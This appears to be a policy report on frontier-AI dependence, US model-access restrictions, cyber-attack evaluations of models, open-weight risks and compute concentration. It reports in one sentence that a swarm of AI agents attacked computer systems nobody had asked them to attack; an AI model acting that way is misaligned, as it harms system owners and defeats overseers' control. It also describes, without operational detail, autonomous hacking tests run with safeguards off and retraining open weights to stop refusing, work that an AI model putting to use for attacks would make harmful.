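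When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it held back only the strongest hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the small group with full access included the US government, and that OpenAI wouldn't name the other organisations.

#### Britain's access

Britain had the best access to frontier models of any foreign government, because its AI Security Institute is good at testing them. The institute evaluated Mythos Preview in April and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its June release. But the Financial Times reported that the institute didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later in September, according to RIA Novosti, Politico reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain their newest models. RIA Novosti is a Russian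 state news agency and has reason to play up a quarrel between allies.

If there was a ban, it wasn't complete. On 1 December the British institute published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had run with the safeguards off, something ordinary customers can't do.

Foreign governments can't read the White House's framework for reviewing new models. The White House decided in August to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October, it was still unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

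### How serious is the dependence?

Woodward and Rogoyski's August 2026 paper, *Sovereign by necessity?*, is the fullest argument that dependence on foreign models is a serious problem. Attackers already use AI to break into computer systems, so defenders increasingly need it too. The June order showed that the United States can withdraw the best models within hours, and almost no country could afford to build its own. The paper therefore recommends that governments negotiate guaranteed access and keep a fallback that nobody else can switch off.

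The paper compares frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. The comparison explains why even allies want an alternative, but it understates what one would cost, because a frontier model falls behind within months while a navigation satellite works for many years after launch.

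The paper also somewhat overstates the harm from the June episode. It describes businesses stopping mid-task because they had built the withdrawn models into their work, but those models had been out for only three days. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could go back to the one they had used the week before. An order covering all of a company's models would do far more harm, and nothing in the June order suggests the government lacks the power to issue one.

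Woodward and Rogoyski consider the objection that the events of June were a one-off, and reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have tried it. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later support their view. In July, CNBC reported that the White House would approve the lists of companies with early access to new models, though the White House called the arrangement voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

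### Training a national model

The UAE has shown that a small country can train a respectable model cheaply. The final pretraining run for its K2-Horizon model would cost about $3 million at rental prices, but it took a tiny fraction of the compute used for Grok 4.

Europe's strongest developer, Mistral, is a private company with paying customers, and it was still about 17 months behind the leader in September 2026. South Korea has a national model programme, but no South Korean developer ranked as high as Mistral on Epoch's September list.

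Britain is trying a cheaper approach. A group of British companies is training an open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, and planned to release it in late 2026. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

These programmes give a country people who know how to train and adapt models, which it can't get by buying a subscription, but they haven't produced a substitute for the leading models in any country.

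### Hosting foreign-owned data centres

The UAE has also gone furthest with hosting. It has a framework agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Allowing for the power used by cooling, a campus of that size filled with Nvidia's GB200s would hold the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

In return, the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, though only part of that is for the campus. So far it has secured a promise of chips that few other countries could get.

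Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a region that hosts a lot of the world's compute. That is plausible for a very large host, since the owners would have billions of dollars' worth of equipment there. But hosting didn't help anyone in June, when customers who used Fable 5 through the big cloud platforms lost it at the same moment as everyone else, because the order applied to Anthropic regardless of where the chips were.

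### Building on open-weight models

India has put more effort into making models useful in its own languages than into reaching the frontier. Its government supports Sarvam, a start-up whose 2025 model Sarvam-M began as an open-weight model from Mistral. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Sarvam's models are used in health care and education. India has also subsidised chips for its developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, put those subsidies at $600 million in 2024.

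Adapting an existing model costs much less than that. Woodward and Rogoyski give these rough prices for what a country with little AI industry could realistically buy:

| What the country gets | Rough cost |
| --- | --- |
| An open-weight model adapted to its languages or needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Its own data centres to run models for government and essential services | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars |
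| Staff who can test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

The second row looks about right for the best open-weight models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, and running that many would cost about $2.8 million a year at $5 per chip-hour. A government that needed ten copies to serve its ministries and hospitals would pay about $28 million a year.

This strategy depends on other countries' developers continuing to publish their models. China could tell its companies to stop, and the United States has considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Neither government could take back a model that a country had already downloaded, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves and own enough chips to run them. The stored model would keep working, though it would slowly go out of date.

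### Pooling resources

The European Union wants to raise €200 billion for AI, partly to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. If the processors were GB200s, each site would have as much computing power as about 253,000 H100s and could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two months. Five sites together would have slightly more compute than Anthropic had at the end of 2025. No single European country, except perhaps France, has plans on that scale.

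Woodward and Rogoyski see high electricity prices as a disadvantage for Europe, where industrial power costs about twice as much as in the United States. The difference should matter little for training, because electricity is only about 3% of the cost of renting a chip, so doubling its price would add about 3% to the rental cost. Getting chips is a bigger problem, since Europe has to import them during a shortage.

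Sharing the EU's gigafactories may be harder than paying for them. A frontier developer would need most of a gigafactory for months, but the countries that helped pay for it will probably each want time for their own universities and companies. If the EU divides the chips among hundreds of projects, it will help many researchers but won't produce a frontier model. The gigafactories were still plans in mid-2026, so it is too early to know how the EU will allocate the chips.

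*Programmable Sovereignty* argues that countries need to pool only enough compute to make their dependence on foreign suppliers reversible, because a supplier can ignore the rules of a country that has nothing to fall back on. Smaller groups of countries could provide that much. India, for example, has a supercomputer with American chips that the UAE paid for.

### Does a country need its own frontier model?

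A country doesn't need a frontier model to have AI that works well in its own language. A model six months or even a year behind the frontier can learn to work well in Hindi or Estonian if someone has good data in those languages. Companies at the frontier may still neglect a small language because it has few customers.

A lagging model also lets a country keep services running if it loses access to frontier models, as long as the lagging model runs on chips the country controls and somebody has practised switching to it. Hospitals and tax offices can do their work with last year's model. Software companies that compete with American ones would lose more, because their rivals would have better tools.

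Much of the daily work of defending a network, such as sorting through logs and deciding which patches to install first, doesn't need a frontier model, but finding unknown flaws before attackers do is harder without one. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos Preview in about two months. Kimi K3 is much weaker at this kind of work. In a joint British and American test of 41 recent flaws, the best closed models ran code of their choosing in about 20 cases, while K3 did so in none.

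How much this matters depends on who is attacking. Criminals who rely on open-weight models have no advantage, because defenders can download the same model on the same day. Hostile states with stronger models of their own do have an advantage, as do criminals who have tricked a closed model into helping. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If so, a country without access would be exposed for about that long, and again each time a new model made a similar jump. It would still benefit when Glasswing's partners fixed widely used software, but they won't check software that only it uses, such as its tax system.

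A national model would help with bargaining mainly by making a refusal less harmful. Some countries already have stronger leverage. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, Taiwan makes most of the processors, and the Dutch company ASML leads the market for the machines that print them. A country that threatened to withhold any of these would hurt itself, but Washington would have to take the threat seriously. Governments could use this leverage to ask for published rules for restricting a model, advance notice and exemptions for allies, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend.

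A country's own frontier model would meet all these needs, but only while it stayed at the frontier. Mistral came close to the record in 2024 but couldn't keep up.

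## How soon do dangerous capabilities spread, and is concentration safer?

Hacking is the best-measured case. In July 2026 a Chinese model that was about to become open-weight completed a simulated attack, a little over three months after the first closed model did. It succeeded much less often than the closed model, and by December the leading American models had succeeded against a far harder target. Concentration can delay the spread of such abilities, which gives defenders time to prepare. It also gives a few companies a great deal of power, and outsiders have limited means of checking how they use it.

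### First success and reliable success

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones, to test whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish it. AISI and CAISI gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 the same test in July, shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights.

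| Model | Completed attempts (of 10) | Average steps (of 32) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 | 22 |
| Best closed models by July | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 1 | 17 |

Measured by first completion of the attack, the lag was 100 days, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of K3. By average progress, K3 was one step ahead of Opus 4.6, which was about five months old. The lag in reliable success couldn't be measured yet, because closed models could finish the attack more often than not and K3 couldn't.

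Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so the date of a first success depends partly on luck and on how often someone runs the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had two completions in ten attempts, while *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports three for GPT-5.5. The second article also reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview had six completions, up from three.

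If 100 real companies had networks as weak as the simulated one, an attacker could expect to break into about 10 of them with K3 and 60 or 70 with the best closed models. Even an unreliable model is therefore a threat to poorly defended organisations, as long as failure does the attacker little harm. Reliability matters more against a single, closely watched target, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

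K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software. K3 had no full successes, while the best closed models averaged 20. With only 41 tasks, K3's true rate of full success could still be as high as about 7%. It did get part of the way on many tasks. With credit for partial progress, it scored 32.2% and the leading American models scored 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

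Earlier open-weight models showed a similar difference between short and long tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that on 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, The Last Ones, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier even when it was new. The institute puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It considers the results on long attacks weaker evidence, because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or persistence.

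### How realistic are the tests?

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Its designers built in a route through it, nobody defends it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The evaluators also gave each model access to the network at the start. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access.

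In other ways, the test could understate what the models can do. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. The evaluators could also run only a few tests on K3 because of how it was hosted.

The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers couldn't buy those versions. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal choosing between the public versions in July might therefore have found K3 more useful than the scores suggest.

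### The harder network

By December, The Last Ones was too easy for the leading models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted attack route. Both Astra models beat it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. On this test, the frontier therefore went from no success to reliable success between two OpenAI releases, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, introduced only ten weeks apart.

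Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But the network again had no defenders, the safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of rapid progress, but weaker evidence of what would happen to a company with an alert security team.

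If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one should match GPT-6 Astra on this kind of task between January and early April 2027. This forecast is based on past lags, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models have made since April. An open-weight model could also get its first success on such a network long before it could succeed every time, as K3 did on the easier network.

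### Why publishing the weights matters

A company that runs a closed model can keep improving its safeguards after release. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that tried to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky and sets stricter limits for them. These measures are imperfect, but the company can fix weaknesses it finds, ban users or withdraw the model.

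Publishing the weights ends that control. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing, and can run it where no developer sees what it is doing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found such retraining takes minutes. If testers discover a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can publish a warning but can't recall the copies. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released K3 under a custom licence. The licence may restrain companies that offer the model openly, but it won't stop a criminal who has downloaded it.

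K3's hardware requirements offer some protection, because few people own a suitable server. Most users will go through a hosting company, which can watch for misuse, though an attacker with money could rent the chips and run a private copy. Smaller models need less hardware, so they offer less of this protection. AISI estimates that one full-length attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those prices, an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the cost of one with Anthropic's. The extra attempts help only if the model succeeds some of the time, so they add little if it always gets stuck at the same step.

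Openness also has benefits for safety. Researchers can examine the internals of an open-weight model, and a hospital can use one without sending its records to an outside company. The institute uses open weights in some of its safety research. For most models those benefits could easily outweigh the risks, so the case for restriction is strongest for the few that show a new and dangerous ability in tests.

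### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should use the lag before dangerous capabilities spread to prepare. Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, was replying to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

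Toner accepts that such models could help people carry out catastrophic attacks, but thinks permanent restriction would fail. A government can monitor frontier developers because they need enormous clusters. But building a model with a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, takes less and less equipment, so a government can't monitor everyone who could do it. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, so that inspectors would start with enrichment plants and eventually have to search people's gardens.

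The alternative is to prepare during what Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", the period when the leaders have an ability but most attackers don't. For hacking, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into defensive software and planning how to recover from large attacks. An earlier academic paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), similarly divides preparation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. Toner also supports modest delays to open releases and tests that detect dangerous abilities early, because both lengthen the buffer.

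Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had such a period. They could use Mythos Preview for defence almost four months before anyone could download K3. Their head start was probably longer in practice, because K3 was much weaker than Mythos Preview. Organisations outside the project had to prepare without Mythos Preview.

The warning about the harder network also took time to reach people. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking risk "Critical" when it unveiled the model on 3 September, according to Mathrubhumi, but AISI did not publish its results until 1 December. An organisation that acted only on those results would have one to four months left if the usual lag holds. A large company could install overdue security updates in that time, but it would be hard to replace old industrial equipment. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to reassess their resilience now,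 according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

Toner concedes that the buffer could be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation more dangerous. Defenders may also have to deal with several new threats at once. These problems are serious, but most would also defeat permanent restriction. A more important limit is that Toner's argument covers people misusing AI, not AI systems that escape their developers' control. For that danger, governments need to watch the frontier itself.

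### Are a few developers easier to control?

Frontier developers are easier to inspect because they are few and need vast amounts of equipment. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules could focus on the five to ten largest companies. The supply chain is even more concentrated, with only one to three suppliers at many stages of AI chip production. By comparison, each of the nuclear goods that governments jointly control has six to 59 manufacturers.

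Under Belfield's staged plan, companies would first tell their governments about large training runs and submit risk assessments. Auditors would check how data centres were using their chips, and an international agency would check the national regulators. Countries that refused to take part couldn't import the best chips, which would give them a strong reason to join.

The number of companies still looks about right. Ten were within a year of the leader in September 2026, but four of them were Chinese, so an agreement among Western governments would leave out a large part of the frontier. The plan also assumes that the most capable models need the most compute. Belfield says it would be much less attractive if better algorithms changed that, and to some extent they already have. On Epoch AI's rough estimates, the 10^26 FLOP threshold Belfield discusses would cover Grok 4 but miss GPT-5,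 which scored higher.

Newer proposals instead focus on what a model can do. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A government agency could also stop a training run if a model became too capable for its safeguards, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). These rules would be far easier to enforce if only a few companies were developing frontier models.

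Having few developers doesn't make each of them safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents belonged to a leading closed developer, so keeping model weights away from criminals wouldn't have prevented the attack.

### Does a lead leave room to slow down?

A country that is well ahead can, in principle, use some of its lead to work on safety. Situational Awareness, an earlier and more hawkish essay, says a healthy lead would give democracies a margin for error as they approach superintelligence. In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, and that coordinating the pace of development could provide that time without giving up the American lead. The November essay still rejects a pause as infeasible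 and undesirable.

Amodei also recognises that a company in front speeds up the whole field, even though it can push its rivals harder towards safer practices. No single company's lead lasts long enough to give it much room to slow down. OpenAI matched Claude Fable 5.2 within days, so Anthropic couldn't have slowed down for months and stayed first unless OpenAI slowed down too. A national lead of several months leaves room for a slowdown only if all the leading American companies agree to it, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult.

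AI companies have been able to delay training briefly. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a delay at Anthropic, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. Both companies were still at the top of the rankings in November, but this doesn't show that either could have slowed down alone for half a year and stayed there.

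How long a national lead would last depends on what happens to China's progress when America slows down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, point out that some of China's ability comes from the United States, through smuggled chips and distillation for example. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Suppose the American lead is ten points on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

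| American progress per year | Chinese progress per year | Lead disappears after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points (a full pause) | 13 points | 9 months |
| 7 points (half the usual pace) | 13 points | 20 months |
| 7 points | 10 points | 40 months |

Thirteen points is roughly China's pace over the year to July 2026, and the ten in the last row is a guess at what its pace might be with less help from American models. At that slower pace, halving the American pace would leave enough time for the year or two of safety work that Amodei wants, but a full pause would not. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why measures against distillation matter to people who want to slow down. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down.

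Ordinary safety rules would use up much less of a lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that they would add 1–2% to the cost of a training run, which would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. If shared progress cuts the compute needed for a given score threefold a year, losing 2% of compute is equivalent to losing about a week. The estimate is a fair answer to the claim that any regulation would hand the lead to China, but it covers only money, and a rule that made companies wait three months before using a model would delay them by the full three months.

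Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that nobody has explained what a "lead" means, or how a slightly better model would produce military dominance. The hacking results partly answer this, because a few months' lead in finding flaws gives defenders time to fix them. They provide little support for the larger claim that whoever leads in AI will dominate other countries, since dominance would also depend on things such as industry, energy and alliances.

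### Power, scrutiny and access

The people asking for time to make AI safer also run the companies that profit from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should be trusted to police itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public, so a slowdown it designed might also protect its position. Amodei's November proposal partly answers this concern by giving enforcement to a public agency. OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits the same day, but Parekh notes that it named no government role or means of enforcement.

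Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, makes a broader case based on human rights in the European Union. When people depend on a company they can't easily replace, its terms of service work like private laws. The company decides what research to allow, which uses to forbid and when to close an account. The danger is greatest if its decisions are secret and nobody can appeal them. Having several models to choose from may not help much, because they can all depend on the same cloud provider or chipmaker.

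Marciniak also argues that concentration weakens outside scrutiny. University researchers without large computing clusters can't reproduce a frontier company's results, and some rely on computing credits from the companies they would need to criticise. This is a problem for safety as well as academic freedom, because outsiders may not catch dangers that the company has missed or prefers not to discuss.

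Britain's tests show that a public body can examine closed models closely, even with their safeguards off. But a company can refuse access, and the institute reportedly didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Giving evaluators a legal right of entry would meet this objection better than voluntary access does. Marciniak accepts that concentration doesn't in itself violate rights and that large companies can provide reliable services to many people. Much of the paper's evidence comes from data centres and industrial robots, so the paper is more useful for explaining how harm could happen than for measuring how much harm frontier AI companies have caused.

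Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is more concerned about unequal access. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so restricting open weights would leave them dependent on a few foreign suppliers. Gomes argues that restrictions could also make AI less safe by pushing people towards unmonitored channels. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that their employees were using forbidden AI tools.

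This is good evidence that people get around bans, but office workers using an unauthorised chatbot are very different from criminals looking for a better hacking model. If a developer withheld its weights, some criminals would find another source, but others would have to wait for one, and Toner hopes to use that delay. Gomes is right that closed models are vulnerable too, because customers can sometimes remove safeguards through a company's own retraining service, but the company can close that service.

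Gomes would keep weights open and put the controls in the hardware. Chips could record large training jobs or limit unapproved ones, and an international body similar to the nuclear inspectorate could check them. This might eventually allow wide access with some oversight. It would do little about K3, which users can run on millions of existing chips without such controls.

A temporary delay for the most dangerous models seems a better compromise for now. If developers waited six months before publishing the weights of a model with a new hacking ability, defenders would have six more months to prepare, and poorer countries would still get the model. But Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so they would have to agree to the delay, and they have commercial reasons to release quickly.

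## Will frontier development become more concentrated?

Compute will probably become more concentrated over the next two years, because Anthropic and OpenAI are adding it faster than the rest of the world. AI that speeds up AI research could also help the leading developers get further ahead, although nobody knows whether that advantage will keep growing. Cheaper models should still catch up on tasks where scores have a ceiling, such as exams.

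### How fast could two labs' share grow?

Anthropic and OpenAI used about 18% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what could happen next with two labs that start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third a year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

That gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. They would have all the world's compute after 5.6 years, so the trend has to end before then.

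The result depends heavily on how fast the world's total grows:

| Growth of world compute per year | Two labs reach 40% | Two labs reach 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3-fold | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 3.3-fold (the average since 2022) | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |

Forecasts for 2026 suggest that the two labs are gaining share at least as fast as in Epoch's illustration. Epoch cites outside forecasts that each will have five to six gigawatts by the end of the year, up from 1.9 for OpenAI and perhaps 1.4 for Anthropic. Measured against Europe 2031's forecast for the whole world, their joint share of AI data-centre power would rise from about 11% to 15–18%. (These shares start below 18% because the two world totals use different methods, so the rise is more informative than the level.)

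The labs also have the money to outbid others for compute. Epoch AI estimates that they make up most of the frontier AI market. But much of the compute they don't yet use is already under long contracts, so they may have to pay a lot for it.

#### Why the growth has to slow

Once the two labs use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper.

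Epoch AI starts from spending of about $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output. If spending doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of today's output. Even that may be too low, because chips have historically become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, so quadrupling computing power each year would take about three times the spending (4 ÷ 1.3). Tripling every year would bring spending to $27 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of today's world output.

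The hyperscalers' spending has been growing by about 70% a year and already takes up most of their operating profits. Epoch AI concludes that the faster growth would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up the whole economy. A slowdown would stop the leaders' share from rising but wouldn't reduce it.

### Deals, mergers and new suppliers

A lab can also get compute from a rival that has too much. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). xAI, by contrast, had more compute than it needed. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that its Grok assistant earned less than $1 billion a year, too little to keep the Colossus 1 data centre busy.

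Anthropic therefore rented all of Colossus 1. The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to AI Directory, which cites SpaceX's stock-market filing. At $1.25 billion a month, the full term would cost about $45 billion.

This deal made the use of compute more concentrated by moving chips equal to nearly 2% of the world's working total at the end of 2025 from a weaker lab to a leading one. But xAI remained a competitor. It kept Colossus 2, planned to expand it to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and was within six months of the leader in September. SpaceX can also take Colossus 1 back at short notice, so Anthropic has less control over it than over chips on a fixed five-year lease.

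Mergers haven't yet reduced the number of frontier developers. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, but SpaceX had no frontier lab of its own. A merger between two of the ten companies within a year of the leader would reduce the number.

New chip suppliers could make it easier for other developers to enter, but so far they have mainly helped the leaders. In April 2026 Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt agreements with Amazon and Google, which both design their own chips. These chips weaken Nvidia's position more than Anthropic's, and they still depend on TSMC's factories. Huawei is a more independent supplier, but a shortage of memory chips limits its output.

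Limits on power and borrowing could hold the leaders back, since they have the largest plans. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, so it would lose far more compute than a small developer if new sites were connected a year late. A credit shortage would probably hurt smaller developers more, because lenders are more likely to drop a start-up without revenue than a company with guarantees from Google or Broadcom.

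### AI that does AI research

AI models can now write much of the code for experiments, run the experiments and analyse the results. A lab with a better model than its rivals may therefore improve its AI faster, especially if it keeps that model to itself and has enough compute to run many copies.

How much this widens the gap depends on whether the effect compounds. Suppose that a leader's AI doubles its normal pace of 14 ECI points a year for six months, then triples it and then quadruples it. A rival gets equally good AI six months later each time:

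| Points gained since the start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | 14 | 35 | 63 |
| Rival | 7 | 21 | 42 |
| Gap | 7 | 14 | 21 |

The gap triples even though the rival's tools are never more than half a year behind. If the leader's pace had stayed at double, the gap would have stopped growing at seven points.

#### How much has research sped up?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

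Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

Public scores allow a rough check. This table uses Epoch AI's September data and the later score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2:

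| | Points a year, February 2024 to autumn 2025 | Points a year, autumn 2025 to November 2026 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's best model | 12.9 | 24.3 | 1.9 |
| Best model from any developer | 14.8 | 21.8 | 1.5 |

The ratios are close to METR's, but each depends on only three scores, and Epoch AI may have revised the older scores since September. The second row is the better guide to how fast the frontier is moving, because Anthropic's best model was more than three points behind the record in autumn 2025 and some of its later gains closed that gap.

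Reasoning models are another possible explanation for faster progress. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had sped up, apparently because of these models. But the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so METR's baseline already includes a year of their effect. If the frontier had gained six points a year before that date and 14 afterwards, continuing at 14 would look like a 1.2-fold speed-up over the baseline. That would leave most of a 1.9-fold speed-up unexplained, and a smaller share of a 1.4-fold one.

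Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests it sees this knowledge as an advantage over them. Its public statements have also been more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two.

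#### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a lab whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses this formula:

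research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the research compute raises progress by 37% even if the researchers work no faster. METR's point about training compute doesn't rule this out, because compute for experiments comes from a separate budget.

This dispute matters for forecasting but has little effect on the argument that frontier development will become more concentrated. If research compute caused much of the speed-up, the labs that can afford the most chips still have the advantage.

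A related dispute is about how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates about ten times. Progress comes from both better methods and larger training runs. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and research compute matter equally, tripling the pace of improvement in methods without extra research compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra then allows for new ideas becoming harder to find.

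METR (2026) guessed in a July note that the figure was only about 3.5 times. Anthropic's statements in the spring implied something like 40 times, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls far too high.

Anthropic's data on its staff don't settle the question. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By the autumn, staff were informally reporting a figure of about 12 times, according to Cotra. People often misjudge their own productivity, so these numbers are weaker evidence than the model scores.

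#### Does it compound?

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Cotra points out that if each improvement speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

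There are good reasons for doubt. If ideas get harder to find, AI has to help more every year just to keep progress at its new pace. Research compute can't grow at recent rates indefinitely, for the same reasons the leaders' total compute can't. The measured speed-up comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for AI to learn from.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that, by August, the public record of improvements to algorithms showed no appreciable acceleration, even though several groups had reported good results from using AI to find them. This may be because labs are keeping their best discoveries secret, or because AI is better at producing promising experiments than at improving on the best known methods.

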